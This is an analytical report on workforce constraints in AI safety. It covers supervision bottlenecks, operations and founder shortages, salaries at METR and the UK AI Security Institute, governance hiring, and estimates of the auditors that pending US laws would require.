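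The case for hiring executives from outside the field is similar to the case for hiring field-builders from outside it. 80,000 Hours says that someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference at a safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. Research leads are harder to recruit from other fields, because someone who knows how to choose good questions in chemistry may still choose bad ones in alignment. But Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, where he applied a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, and he is now one of Resolution's founders. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a keynote from October 2025, Irving called for more people like this, arguing that researchers approach alignment from only a handful of angles and that a few well-placed ideas from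 other disciplines could have a disproportionate effect.

People who can set a direction in alignment research today therefore seem scarce. It is much less certain that research managers and executives are, because their skills are common elsewhere. Even for research leads, employers could probably do more to recruit from other fields. In the model above, with 26% growth and no departures, raising the share of experienced entrants from 10% to 20% would increase the share of experienced people from 38% to 45%. A trainee takes five years to count toward that share.

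Outsiders would still need time to learn the field, and few programmes give them that time. Larkin lists a recent exception, the Anthropic Residency, which pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. Anthropic will be well placed to hire them afterwards.

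## How management and operations limit growth

Everyone who joins an organisation, whether a new fellow or an experienced outsider, takes up the time of the people who already run it. In 1959 the economist Edith Penrose based a general theory of company growth on this fact. She argued that even an organisation with plenty of money and good applicants can grow only as fast as its existing managers can absorb newcomers.

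### Penrose's argument and the evidence for it

*Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024) traces Penrose's ideas to the summer of 1954, when she watched managers make decisions inside the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemical company. *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management* (Kor and Mahoney, 2004) quotes her description of a management team as "a collection of individuals who have had experience in working together". A company can hire an able manager within weeks, but that person does not yet know how colleagues work, who decides what, or what the company has already tried. The existing managers have to teach them this on the job while still running the business.

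Mahoney (2009) explains in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* that existing managers have to greet, install and instruct each new manager, so their time determines how many a company can absorb in a given period. If the company hires faster than that, its work suffers. This limits how fast the company can grow, but not how large it can get, because new managers can help train the next group once they have learned the job.

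Economists test the theory by looking for the "Penrose effect", a tendency for companies that grow fast in one period to slow down in the next. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. When a firm's own hiring made it grow 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year, it grew about 4.4 points slower than usual the next, after allowing for its size and age. The effect was stronger in firms with fewer than about 11 employees (5.0 points) than in larger ones (3.0 points). Most technical AI safety organisations are in the smaller group.

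The true effect is probably smaller. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues compared each firm with its own average over only about four yearly observations. One unusually good year raises that average and makes the other years look worse. In the simplest version of this method, four observations per firm would produce an apparent slowdown of about 2.5 points even if last year's growth had no effect on this year's.

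A slowdown also doesn't prove that managers are the cause. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, found the same pattern among Swedish firms, but suspected that the main problem was a lack of new opportunities close to the firms' existing business. They also cite the economist Paul Geroski, who inferred that the costs of expanding a business were low because they have little visible effect on growth rates.

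*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005) supports Penrose's explanation more directly. It reports that Japanese firms in the United States slowed down after rapid growth in industries where much of the knowledge was tacit, or hard to write down. This would follow if training limits growth, because newcomers cannot learn tacit knowledge from a manual. The firms also slowed down in highly unionised industries, where training is a less obvious explanation.

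Research taste is largely tacit, so the effect should be strong in AI safety organisations. But Anthropic has grown tenfold since the end of 2023, which shows that the limit can be far above the field's present growth rate. Anthropic could pay for managers with experience at other technology companies, which presumably helped.

Mergers bring in managers who have already worked together, but the evidence is mixed on whether this gets around the limit. An earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms found that acquisitions were followed by faster hiring, but Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions in the Netherlands slowed hiring slightly at first and sped it up only after two to four years. If nonprofits follow the Dutch pattern, Resolution's merger with Timaeus will probably not speed up its hiring before 2028.

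### A ceiling on growth from within

A simple formula shows how supervision could limit the growth of a whole field. Suppose each senior supervises k juniors, who take about T years to finish their training. A share p of them then become seniors, and a fraction d of the existing seniors leave each year. The annual growth in the number of seniors is about

g = pk/T − d

Suppose k = 3, p = 0.5, T = 4 and d = 0.1. Ten seniors supervise 30 juniors. Each year 7.5 juniors finish, 3.75 of them become seniors and one senior leaves, so the number of seniors grows by 2.75, or 27.5%. If the number of juniors per senior stays the same, the whole workforce can't grow faster than 27.5% a year unless it brings in seniors from elsewhere.

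This is close to the 20 to 30% growth estimated for technical work, but nobody has measured any of the four inputs, so the agreement means little. Changing one input at a time moves the ceiling a long way:

| Input | Illustrative value | Worse value | Growth | Better value | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juniors per senior (k) | 3 | 2 | 15% | 4 | 40% |
| Share who become seniors (p) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.6 | 35% |
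| Years of training (T) | 4 | 5 | 20% | 3 | 40% |
| Seniors who leave each year (d) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 22.5% | 0.05 | 32.5% |

The formula also overstates the ceiling, because it assumes that a quarter of the juniors finish every year. In a growing field the oldest cohort is the smallest, so if every junior takes exactly four years, fewer than a quarter finish in any year and the ceiling falls to about 18%.

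The number of juniors per senior is probably the cheapest input to change, because research managers can take over part of the supervision. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each junior needs three hours of supervision a week, only one of which requires a research lead. Thirty juniors take up 90 hours of the ten seniors' time. Ten more juniors would need another 30 hours, which one full-time research manager could supply by taking over some of the planning and feedback. Hiring them would raise the ceiling from 27.5% to 40% and add only the manager's salary to those of the juniors.

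This works only if the juniors still learn as much. If the share who become seniors fell from 50% to 37.5% because they had less contact with research leads, the gain would disappear.

The other inputs look harder to improve. Even if no seniors left, growth would rise only to 37.5%. More juniors might become seniors if leadership brought better pay and status, but that would require raising every leader's pay. Training time is the hardest to change, because people seem to need years of practice to acquire research taste. Recruiting experienced people from other fields avoids this wait, and one such recruit a year for every ten seniors adds ten percentage points to growth.

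### What operations staff do for growth

Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as contracts, payroll, recruitment and events. In a small research organisation, the director often does much of it. If recruiting a researcher and settling them in takes 60 hours of administrative work, and the director can spare 240 hours a year, the organisation can hire only four people a year, even if it has the money, candidates and supervisors for ten. A head of operations would make the other six hires possible, but a second would not allow any more, because the other limits would still be ten.

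*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are particularly scarce, and that leaving these posts empty might stop an organisation from growing. Żurek based this partly on five interviews with senior operations professionals and other unpublished data, so the claim is plausible but has little public evidence behind it. Nobody has published figures on how many research hires organisations have postponed because they lacked operations staff.

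She and others in the field distinguish "hard" from "soft" operations. Hard operations includes finance and legal work, for which organisations can usually hire people from outside AI safety. Soft operations includes programme management and talent management, for which employers usually want someone who knows the field. A fellowship manager, for example, may have to decide which mentors to invite, which applicants suit them, and whether a struggling project needs more time or a different question. The distinction also depends on the organisation's size, because in a small one the same person may do the accounts and run the fellowship.

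Field-building means enlarging and connecting the field, for example by running training programmes, advising people on careers or helping donors choose where to give. It overlaps with soft operations but requires more strategic judgement. Żurek thinks even a junior field-builder needs a deep understanding of the risks, a broad network and knowledge of many organisations, and that much of this can't be learned from a reading group. She had been in AI safety for only four months when she published her review, and credits a six-month fellowship with making her move into the field possible.

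Few programmes offer this kind of training. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which provides workspace for AI safety organisations, counted about seven fellowships for people outside research. They expected these to produce around 300 fellows that year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 from about 20 research fellowships. They also estimated that organisations hire only five to ten field-building generalists a year from the existing programmes. To help fill the gap, they started the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 people who work on projects such as organising a conference or building a recruitment system for several small employers.

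According to Kairos and Constellation, an opening outside research often attracts hundreds of applicants but at most five who meet the core requirements. Both organizations have an interest in reporting a shortage, since they are promoting their solution to applicants and donors. More importantly, the core requirements include meaningful knowledge of AI safety, commitment and general competence. An experienced manager who is new to the field does not meet them, so the low count is evidence of a shortage only if newcomers could not learn what they need soon after starting.

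### Whether insiders are necessary

Two linked interview studies from 2026 looked at this question from both sides. The researchers were themselves generalists trying to enter AI safety, which they said made them more likely to see a problem.

The first study drew on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written answer. Most participants ran operations, finance or hiring at field-building and governance organisations. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist posts in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years or decades to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to build relationships with institutions, and reported excellent results quickly. Participants disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without a research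 background, and another thought seniority mattered more.

If people can learn what they need within weeks, requiring prior knowledge excludes candidates who could acquire it before their probation ended. Such quick learning would also weaken the distinction between hard and soft operations. But the participants were describing people their organisations had hired, who probably learned faster than a typical outsider.

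The shortage was also uneven. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the posts they filled each year were related to operations, but the leader of a small research organisation did not consider operations hiring a major problem, having recently found someone through a referral. Personal contacts can solve the problem for one employer without solving it for those who have fewer.

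Some organisations may need better records as well as more people. One participant had joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to reconstruct its history by asking former staff. Missing records make Penrose's limit worse, because newcomers must learn from colleagues what they could have read. Writing down routine procedures would free some of those colleagues' time without any new hires, although it would help less with tacit knowledge.

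The second study added 25 interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, and seven were with organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment or training. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, consulting and technology, and 13 of them described the move as the most complicated of their careers. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort. Five had started their own projects or businesses, and three were considering it.

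Employers gave conflicting accounts of the applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to start, while another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Applications written with AI tools made it harder to tell strong candidates from weak ones.

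Five of the people interviewed about hiring described questions that were meant to test an applicant's values but mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Such questions can reject outsiders who care about AI risk while passing insiders who don't care much. A public-health professional with more than 20 years' experience said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound, although much of public health work involves acting quickly on poor information.

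These interviews show that some employers reject experienced people for weak reasons, but not how often. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the first study, and this probably attracted people with frustrating experiences. The researchers also did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, and nobody tested whether the rejected candidates could have done the work.

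Readers of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* disagree about the same question. The reader who cited the Sierra Club also listed labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements, and argued that tens of thousands of people in them have experience of organising and field-building. Many belong to professional networks and have LinkedIn profiles. This reader thinks that employers who cannot find such people may be looking in the wrong places, and that employers who prefer people they already know should say so instead of claiming that no others exist.

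Żurek had already told another commenter that experienced field-builders are hard to find as a group. This explains why a general advertisement might fail, but it doesn't rule out approaching trade unions or health charities directly. A stronger defence of hiring insiders is that recruiting volunteers for a local campaign is different from judging which research programme deserves more fellows, though this applies only to some field-building posts. Someone who has trained hundreds of volunteer group leaders could probably help run a network of university groups, with a colleague to advise on the technical content. The claim that almost no suitable candidates exist outside the field will remain untested until several employers search there directly and report the results.

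### Founders and leaders

New organisations are another way around the limit on growth, because each has its own manager. The gain is smaller if the founder was already supervising people elsewhere. If a research lead leaves three juniors to start an organisation of five, the number of supervised posts rises by at most two at first, unless someone else takes over supervising the original three.

Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that founders and training programmes are the primary constraints on the field. He wrote that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, but the number of researchers in the field was growing by only 25%. The field would need to grow by 33% a year to become ten times larger in eight years, and by 78% a year to become a hundred times larger. He thinks too few people become founders because research brings more status and pay, and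 because the caution that draws people to AI safety makes them reluctant to take risks. He also blames grantmakers for deliberately slowing the growth of some young organisations.

Kidd has founded organisations himself and described the post as a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would like. His growth figures show that the number of willing mentors is rising faster than the number of working researchers. A lack of founders could explain the difference, but so could too little money or too few mentors who meet the standard.

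A commenter replied that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit FAR.AI can already absorb large numbers of people, so the field would not need new organisations just to grow. He did want more organisations, but only under founders who understood the problem well. Unlike a company that loses customers when its product is poor, a safety nonprofit may keep its grants for years despite a poor strategy. He expected that encouraging inexperienced founders would mostly produce businesses that sell training environments to AI companies and make matters worse. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such businesses that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. The commenter thought this proved little, because selling training environments had only recently become profitable.

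The best evidence of a shortage comes from Coefficient Giving, which has money for new projects and says it lacks people to lead them. It believes that most of the activities that would help the world handle advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include:

- policy advice and advocacy in important countries that the field has neglected
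- better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave
- software that would let companies develop models in a secure computing environment, or detect attempts to steal model weights
- tools for detecting dangerous behaviour by AI systems in everyday use
- systems for reporting AI incidents, and technology for verifying international treaties on AI

Coefficient Giving therefore sometimes defines a project itself, searches for a founder and persuades that person to accept funding. This takes far more staff time than assessing applications, and Coefficient Giving has advertised for recruiters to do the searching.

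A funder that pays recruiters to find founders presumably does have trouble finding them, but the lack of applications may have other causes. Capable people may not know the money is available, or may assume funders would reject anyone without a research record. Żurek notes that incubators (which help founders start organisations) and funders usually look for credibility, and that most people in the field earn it through research. This filters out people who might be better at running organisations than at writing papers.

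Żurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and knew of no incubator that had published data on whether it lacked good applicants. She guessed that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of these achieve much. McAleese's figures are consistent with her guess about the number of new organisations, since growth of 24% a year in a list of 67 technical organisations implies roughly 13 to 16 new ones annually. The evidence that existing organisations lack leaders is just as thin, and consists mainly of reports that a few organisations have spent a long time looking for a leader.

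Coefficient Giving's searches could provide better evidence about whether the field is short of potential founders. If its recruiters quickly find capable people once they can offer a defined project with secure funding, the field mainly lacked a way to reach founders. If they approach hundreds of suitable people and nearly all decline or prove unable to do the work, founders are scarce.

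## How organisations hire and compete for staff as they grow

A supervisor with time for one more person has good reason to be careful about who it is. Suppose a good hire adds $400,000 of value a year beyond their salary, and a bad one costs $200,000 before leaving. An employer with supervision to spare should hire anyone with more than a one in three chance of working out. If there is only one place, hiring this applicant also means giving up the next one. Suppose that keeping the place open for someone else is worth $160,000 on average. The employer should then hire only if the chance of success, q, satisfies

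400,000q − 200,000(1 − q) > 160,000

which requires a chance above 60%. An applicant with an even chance would get the job from the first employer and a rejection from the second.

This caution helps to explain why the employers MATS Research interviewed rely so heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague who has. Suppose such colleagues warmly endorse strong candidates three times as often as weak ones. If an applicant has a 50% chance of being strong, an endorsement raises it to 75%, which is enough for the cautious employer. A letter from a professor who praises every student leaves it at 50%. Applicants who have already worked with people in the field therefore have an advantage, even if employers don't favour insiders for their own sake.

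Fellowships supply such endorsements. A mentor watches a fellow work for about three months, and an employer who trusts the mentor can use that assessment instead of paying for its own trial. However, programmes select fellows on much weaker evidence. An applicant rejected after a quick review misses both the training and the reference that employers will later ask for.

### Proposed changes to selection

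Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, solely to identify people who work well in their organisation. They thought this would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, though the trials would produce less research. A three-month programme is only a little over three times as long, so some of the gain would have to come from trying out more people at once.

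Whether it is worthwhile to try out more candidates for less time depends on how much accuracy the shorter trial loses. Suppose an employer wants ten people and can watch either 100 candidates for three months or 450 for four weeks. If ratings after three months have a correlation of 0.7 with later performance, the ten with the best ratings will perform about 1.23 standard deviations above the average candidate. The four-week trial does at least as well if its correlation is 0.52 or higher, provided the extra 350 candidates are as good as the first 100.

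That leaves room for a fair amount of error. But if even three months is often too short to show who can work independently, four weeks would probably show less. Long trials also suit students better than people with jobs, who would have to resign or use most of a year's leave. Such trials could therefore drive away the experienced candidates the field most lacks.

Another proposal is for mentors to give every departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little of a mentor's time. Mentors might come to praise everyone, as professors do, especially if a programme's reputation depends on its fellows finding jobs. Employers could check for this by comparing each mentor's past ratings with how those fellows later performed. Evaluations would not help outsiders who have never had a mentor in the field, and might put them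 at a greater disadvantage.

Employers could also share candidates, as Żurek proposes for fellowships. METR already does this internally by merging the applications for its research jobs, so people who applied for one need not apply again.

A less obvious drawback of sharing assessments between employers is that a good candidate has fewer chances to be noticed. Suppose four employers each have a 60% chance of overlooking a particular good candidate. She has an 87% chance of passing at least one assessment if they judge her independently, but only a 40% chance if all four rely on the same assessment. Employers that share names but not scores would avoid this problem and keep most of the benefit, though each would have to do its own testing.

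### Transfers and headcount at frontier AI companies

According to MATS Research, frontier AI companies sometimes hire safety researchers from fellowships, particularly researchers with a speciality such as evaluating language models. Jobs building safety methods into products mostly go to the companies' own engineers.

Engineers who transfer from product teams to safety teams add to the AI safety workforce, but their new jobs may never appear on a job board, and fellowship placement figures do not include them. Transfers are also one of the few ways a safety team can gain experienced workers without taking them from another safety employer.

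Headcount limits hold back some large organisations. Unlike a shortage of money, these limits are set internally, so M in the model introduced at the start is a decision that neither donors nor applicants can change. Fellowships may partly get around the limits if fixed-term fellows do not count against a team's permanent posts.

### METR's search for staff

METR depends less on personal endorsements than most of the employers MATS interviewed. METR's *Careers* lists a coding screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. Most candidates do some combination of these, and METR pays for the work tests and the trial. METR said in a March 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, that it judges candidates mainly by the work tests. An outsider can pass the tests without knowing anyone, and can spare two days for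 a trial more easily than four weeks.

METR has offered higher pay as it has looked for people. In 2024, it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In March 2026, it offered researchers $250,000 to $450,000 and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional ones. By that summer, its main technical post paid $286,000 to $503,000. The three posts are not identical, but the rise in pay is consistent with a real shortage under the Economic Policy Institute's test.

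The bottom of the salary range rose by $36,000 between March and the summer. Giving all 35 employees the same increase would cost about $1.3 million a year, enough to pay three people in the middle of the new range.

METR seems to have grown slowly despite its funding. It went from 31 FTEs in McAleese's count to 35 staff eleven months later, an increase of about 13%, though the two figures may not count exactly the same people. Technical work as a whole grew by 20 to 30% a year. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said a lack of people limits how many questions it can study, especially about how models reason internally. According to 金融界, he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

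METR is short of engineers as well as people with research taste. Its main technical job advertisement was primarily for the team that runs and maintains its evaluations, where METR wanted skill in software engineering and research execution much more than in research science. Many engineers outside AI safety have those skills. METR's trouble hiring them probably comes from its high standard, competition with AI companies, or engineers not knowing the job exists.

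Some of METR's newer work also needs many staff. It has started placing researchers inside AI companies, for up to several weeks at a time, to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that six were working in Anthropic's offices, equal to about a sixth of METR's staff in August.

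METR is recruiting senior staff from another profession. Its August 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, offers $402,048 to $578,583 to someone who has investigated serious security incidents from start to finish. Candidates need to know how companies train and deploy frontier models, but they don't need to have worked in AI safety. METR counts experience in law enforcement or transport accident investigation as an advantage. It is prepared to pay the person it hires more than it pays most of its researchers.

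METR accepts computing power but no money from frontier AI companies or their employees, so it needs other donors to help it match the companies' salaries. Its president, Chris Painter, said METR's salaries are close to those at the companies but come without equity. He thought that more company employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then expand very quickly.

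METR may be able to recruit many people from frontier AI companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed an open letter warning that AI may be developing faster than humans can control it. If 2% of them joined METR, its staff would grow by about three quarters. However, signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up equity, and many of the signatories may not have the skills METR needs.

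### The UK AI Security Institute's pay scale

The UK AI Security Institute also has money and wants more staff, but it pays much less. It sought researchers and engineers at every level from junior to principal for its *Misuse Red Team*, which attacks the safeguards on AI models, with a deadline of 30 September 2026. Candidates could face six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. They must also pass a criminal record check and basic security vetting, though the institute may be able to hire people of any nationality.

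The post pays £65,000 to £145,000, or about $87,000 to $195,000. METR's lowest advertised salary for its main technical post is nearly 50% higher than the top of that range. The institute's pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, worth about £21,600 a year at the top of the scale, closes only a small part of the gap.

The limits of the pay scale have not changed for over a year. *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, a spring 2025 advertisement for a post at the institute, listed the same totals at every level. Pay consists of a civil service base salary and a technical allowance. At the top level, the base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. This gives employees a larger pension contribution but no additional pay.

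| Employer and post | Date | Advertised salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, research engineer | 2024 | $180,000 to $420,000 |
| METR, researcher | March 2026 | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| METR, main technical post | Summer 2026 | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| METR, cyberforensics | August 2026 | $402,000 to $579,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical post | Spring 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical post | September 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 |

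The institute's budget is growing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would invest an additional £120 million in the institute. Even a third of that would pay for about 240 person-years at the top salary, including pension. A larger budget lets the institute create more posts, but it does not help the institute outbid other employers for a research lead unless the pay scale changes.

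Low pay has not stopped the institute from becoming one of the largest technical safety employers. It offers access to models before release and direct influence on a government, which few nonprofits can match. The pay ceiling is more likely to have an effect at senior level. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* invited potential research directors to express interest. Irving and other researchers had already left the institute to form Resolution. There is no public evidence that pay was the reason, but Resolution is not bound by the institute's pay ceiling.

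### Whether higher pay adds researchers or moves them

Most of Resolution's first staff were already in the field. Barnes has argued that METR, by contrast, mostly hired people who were new to it. By her count, only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical safety before joining. A commenter replied by naming 14 people, including Barnes, who had spent years around AI safety and would probably have done related work elsewhere. Barnes answered that some had come straight from university and others had worked on grants or policy, not technical research.

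A student who joins METR is new to the AI safety workforce, but METR's job offer did not make the workforce larger if a similar organisation would otherwise have hired them. An organisation can therefore hire more new entrants than it adds to the workforce.

Barnes contrasted METR with Anthropic, where she listed 30 people who had spent years on safety at other AI companies, universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so of them. McAleese counted 40 full-time-equivalent safety staff at Anthropic. Some of the 30 may now do other work, but a large part of Anthropic's safety expertise evidently came from other employers.

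What such moves cost the field depends on whether anyone fills the jobs left behind. Suppose higher pay attracts n people, a share m of whom leave other safety jobs, and new entrants to the field fill a share r of those jobs. The workforce then grows by

n × (1 − m(1 − r))

With illustrative figures, the answer differs greatly by seniority:

| Ten hires | From other safety jobs (m) | Old jobs refilled by new entrants (r) | Growth of the workforce | Jobs left empty elsewhere |
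| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior researchers | 60% | 90% | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Research leads | 80% | 20% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Security investigators | 10% | 50% | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Hiring juniors away from other organisations does little harm, because so many fellows are looking for work. Higher pay for security investigators mostly brings in people from outside AI safety. Higher pay for research leads mainly moves them between organisations, and each post left empty may leave several juniors without a supervisor. A donor might still fund such a move if the lead would achieve more in the new job, but should not count it as growth in the workforce.

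Other employers may also raise pay to keep their staff, and nonprofits are unlikely to outbid them. Even Google loses senior people to competitors. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, were leaving in the same week in June. Neither departure was specifically about safety.

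Some people leave AI companies for reasons other than money. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained his move to METR without mentioning pay. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels was leaving Google for independent safety research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week, and Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits that resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

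Three departures are weak evidence of how many people leave, and no employer seems to have published a departure rate for its safety staff. But Benton says many safety researchers he knows at the companies feel trapped in a race to build superintelligence. If he is right, METR's independence may attract some of them even without equity. Each move would strengthen outside scrutiny of the companies but weaken a safety team inside one of them, and would not enlarge the workforce.

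## The shortage of people who know both AI and government

Governance employers meet many candidates who understand AI but not how government works. MATS Research identified this as the main skills gap in its late-2025 interviews. Technically strong candidates often did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what powers regulators have.

An adviser who wants a US state to require outside tests of AI models needs enough technical knowledge to say what the tests should measure, and she must explain it in a short memo to legislators who have never trained a model. She also has to know who decides, and an AI expert who doesn't could easily lobby the wrong people. The Massachusetts Senate, for example, passed such a requirement in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to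 require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version has no AI provisions, and that six legislators have been negotiating a joint text since July 30. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a joint text by January 5.

The adviser also needs to accept partial wins. According to Irwin, the original draft of New York's RAISE Act required AI companies to hire outside auditors, but the version the governor signed did not. Those who had argued for audits still got a law with safety and reporting duties.

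MATS Research's interviewees thought that people cannot learn political timing, or how to work with opponents, from reading alone. MATS recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which it considers far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. But each placement needs a host with time to supervise, and a shortage of supervisors' time also limits technical mentoring.

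Formal rules then narrow the pool. Suppose 500 people understand AI well enough for a certain government post in Washington. If half would live there, 60% have the right citizenship and could get a clearance, and 20% have worked in government, only 30 remain:

500 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 30

The shares are invented, and multiplying them exaggerates the loss, because people who have worked in Congress are more likely than others to be citizens and to live in Washington. But some posts also require a law or policy degree.

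### Thin evidence on governance hiring

Clarke's 2023 survey is still the most comprehensive public account of what governance employers want. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, it found that nonprofits, think tanks and AI companies all needed researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, and that some company teams wanted people to help put policies into practice. The survey predates every auditing measure discussed below. The MATS interviews are newer, but only a minority of the 23 concerned governance. Żurek also cites unpublished data suggesting a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. She is less certain about governance than about any other part of her review.

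She found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, and guesses that people finishing them each year number in the mid-hundreds. McAleese counted about 500 non-technical FTEs in 2025, so there is about one new governance fellow a year for each existing worker, compared with three or four in technical work. But growth of 30% would create only about 150 non-technical posts a year, so new fellows would outnumber new posts in non-technical work too.

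Żurek thinks some governance fellowships may have unfilled places because too few applicants meet the basic requirements. If so, governance resembles technical work, where many people apply but employers consider few of them ready. The evidence is too weak to say whether the shortage is worse in governance than in technical work.

### Laws that create demand for auditors

Independent auditing is a better test, because legislators are creating the demand for it and the dates are public. Auditors have to check technical claims about a model and judge whether a company's internal rules work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can do both. Irwin warned in November that training enough auditors may take longer than many expect.

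Illinois has enacted the only auditing law so far. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits are fairly narrow. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors check whether a company has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a company with a weak plan could pass. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and that penalties for breaking the law are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

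The Massachusetts Senate proposal, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would add tests of the models themselves. The amendment, offered on July 23, calls for an annual audit and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk, test how far the models can automate AI research, and say where they disagree with the company's risk report. They would have access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents.

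Both duties could start on January 1, 2027. The same amendment requires the attorney general to set qualification standards for evaluators and help new evaluation organisations with funding, but allows a year to produce a plan for this. Companies could therefore need evaluators before the state has decided who qualifies.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions are good enough. This second requirement would begin up to a year after the Commerce Department first licenses a verifier with room for a client. Waiting for an available verifier avoids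 requiring work that nobody can do, but it also means the requirement would never begin if no applicant qualified for a licence.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the July bill as pending in committee in September, and Irwin thought it unlikely to pass in this Congress. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the other, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers. So does the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced the same week and which would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

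A voluntary agreement may create demand sooner than any of these. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by December 31. The internal teams could draw on the same people as the auditors. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

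| Measure | Outside checks | Earliest start | Position on December 6, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House agreement | An external auditor, with no date for finishing | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary, six companies |
| Illinois | Annual audit against the company's own plan | January 1, 2028 | Signed into law |
| Massachusetts | Annual audit, evaluation at least every 120 days | January 1, 2027 | In negotiation, lapses after January 5 |
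| FRONTIER Act, July text | Annual audit, and reports at least every six months on the largest companies | A year after enactment for most companies' audits, later for the reports | Not passed, revised by Trahan |

### How many auditors a regime would need

None of these measures says how many people an audit takes, but a rough estimate is possible. Let C be the number of companies, E the evaluations of each company per year, p the people on each evaluation, w the weeks it takes, a the person-weeks in the annual audit, and W the weeks an auditor works in a year. The number of full-time auditors is

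N = C × (E × p × w + a) / W

Assume that each regime covers the six companies in the White House agreement. An evaluation takes 12 people eight weeks, with three people each on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research. The annual audit takes five people six weeks, and auditors work 44 weeks a year. The Massachusetts rules would then require

N = 6 × (3 × 12 × 8 + 30) / 44 ≈ 43

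| Regime | Checks on each company per year | Auditors needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | One audit | 4 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | One audit, two assessments | 30 |
| Massachusetts | One audit, three evaluations | 43 |
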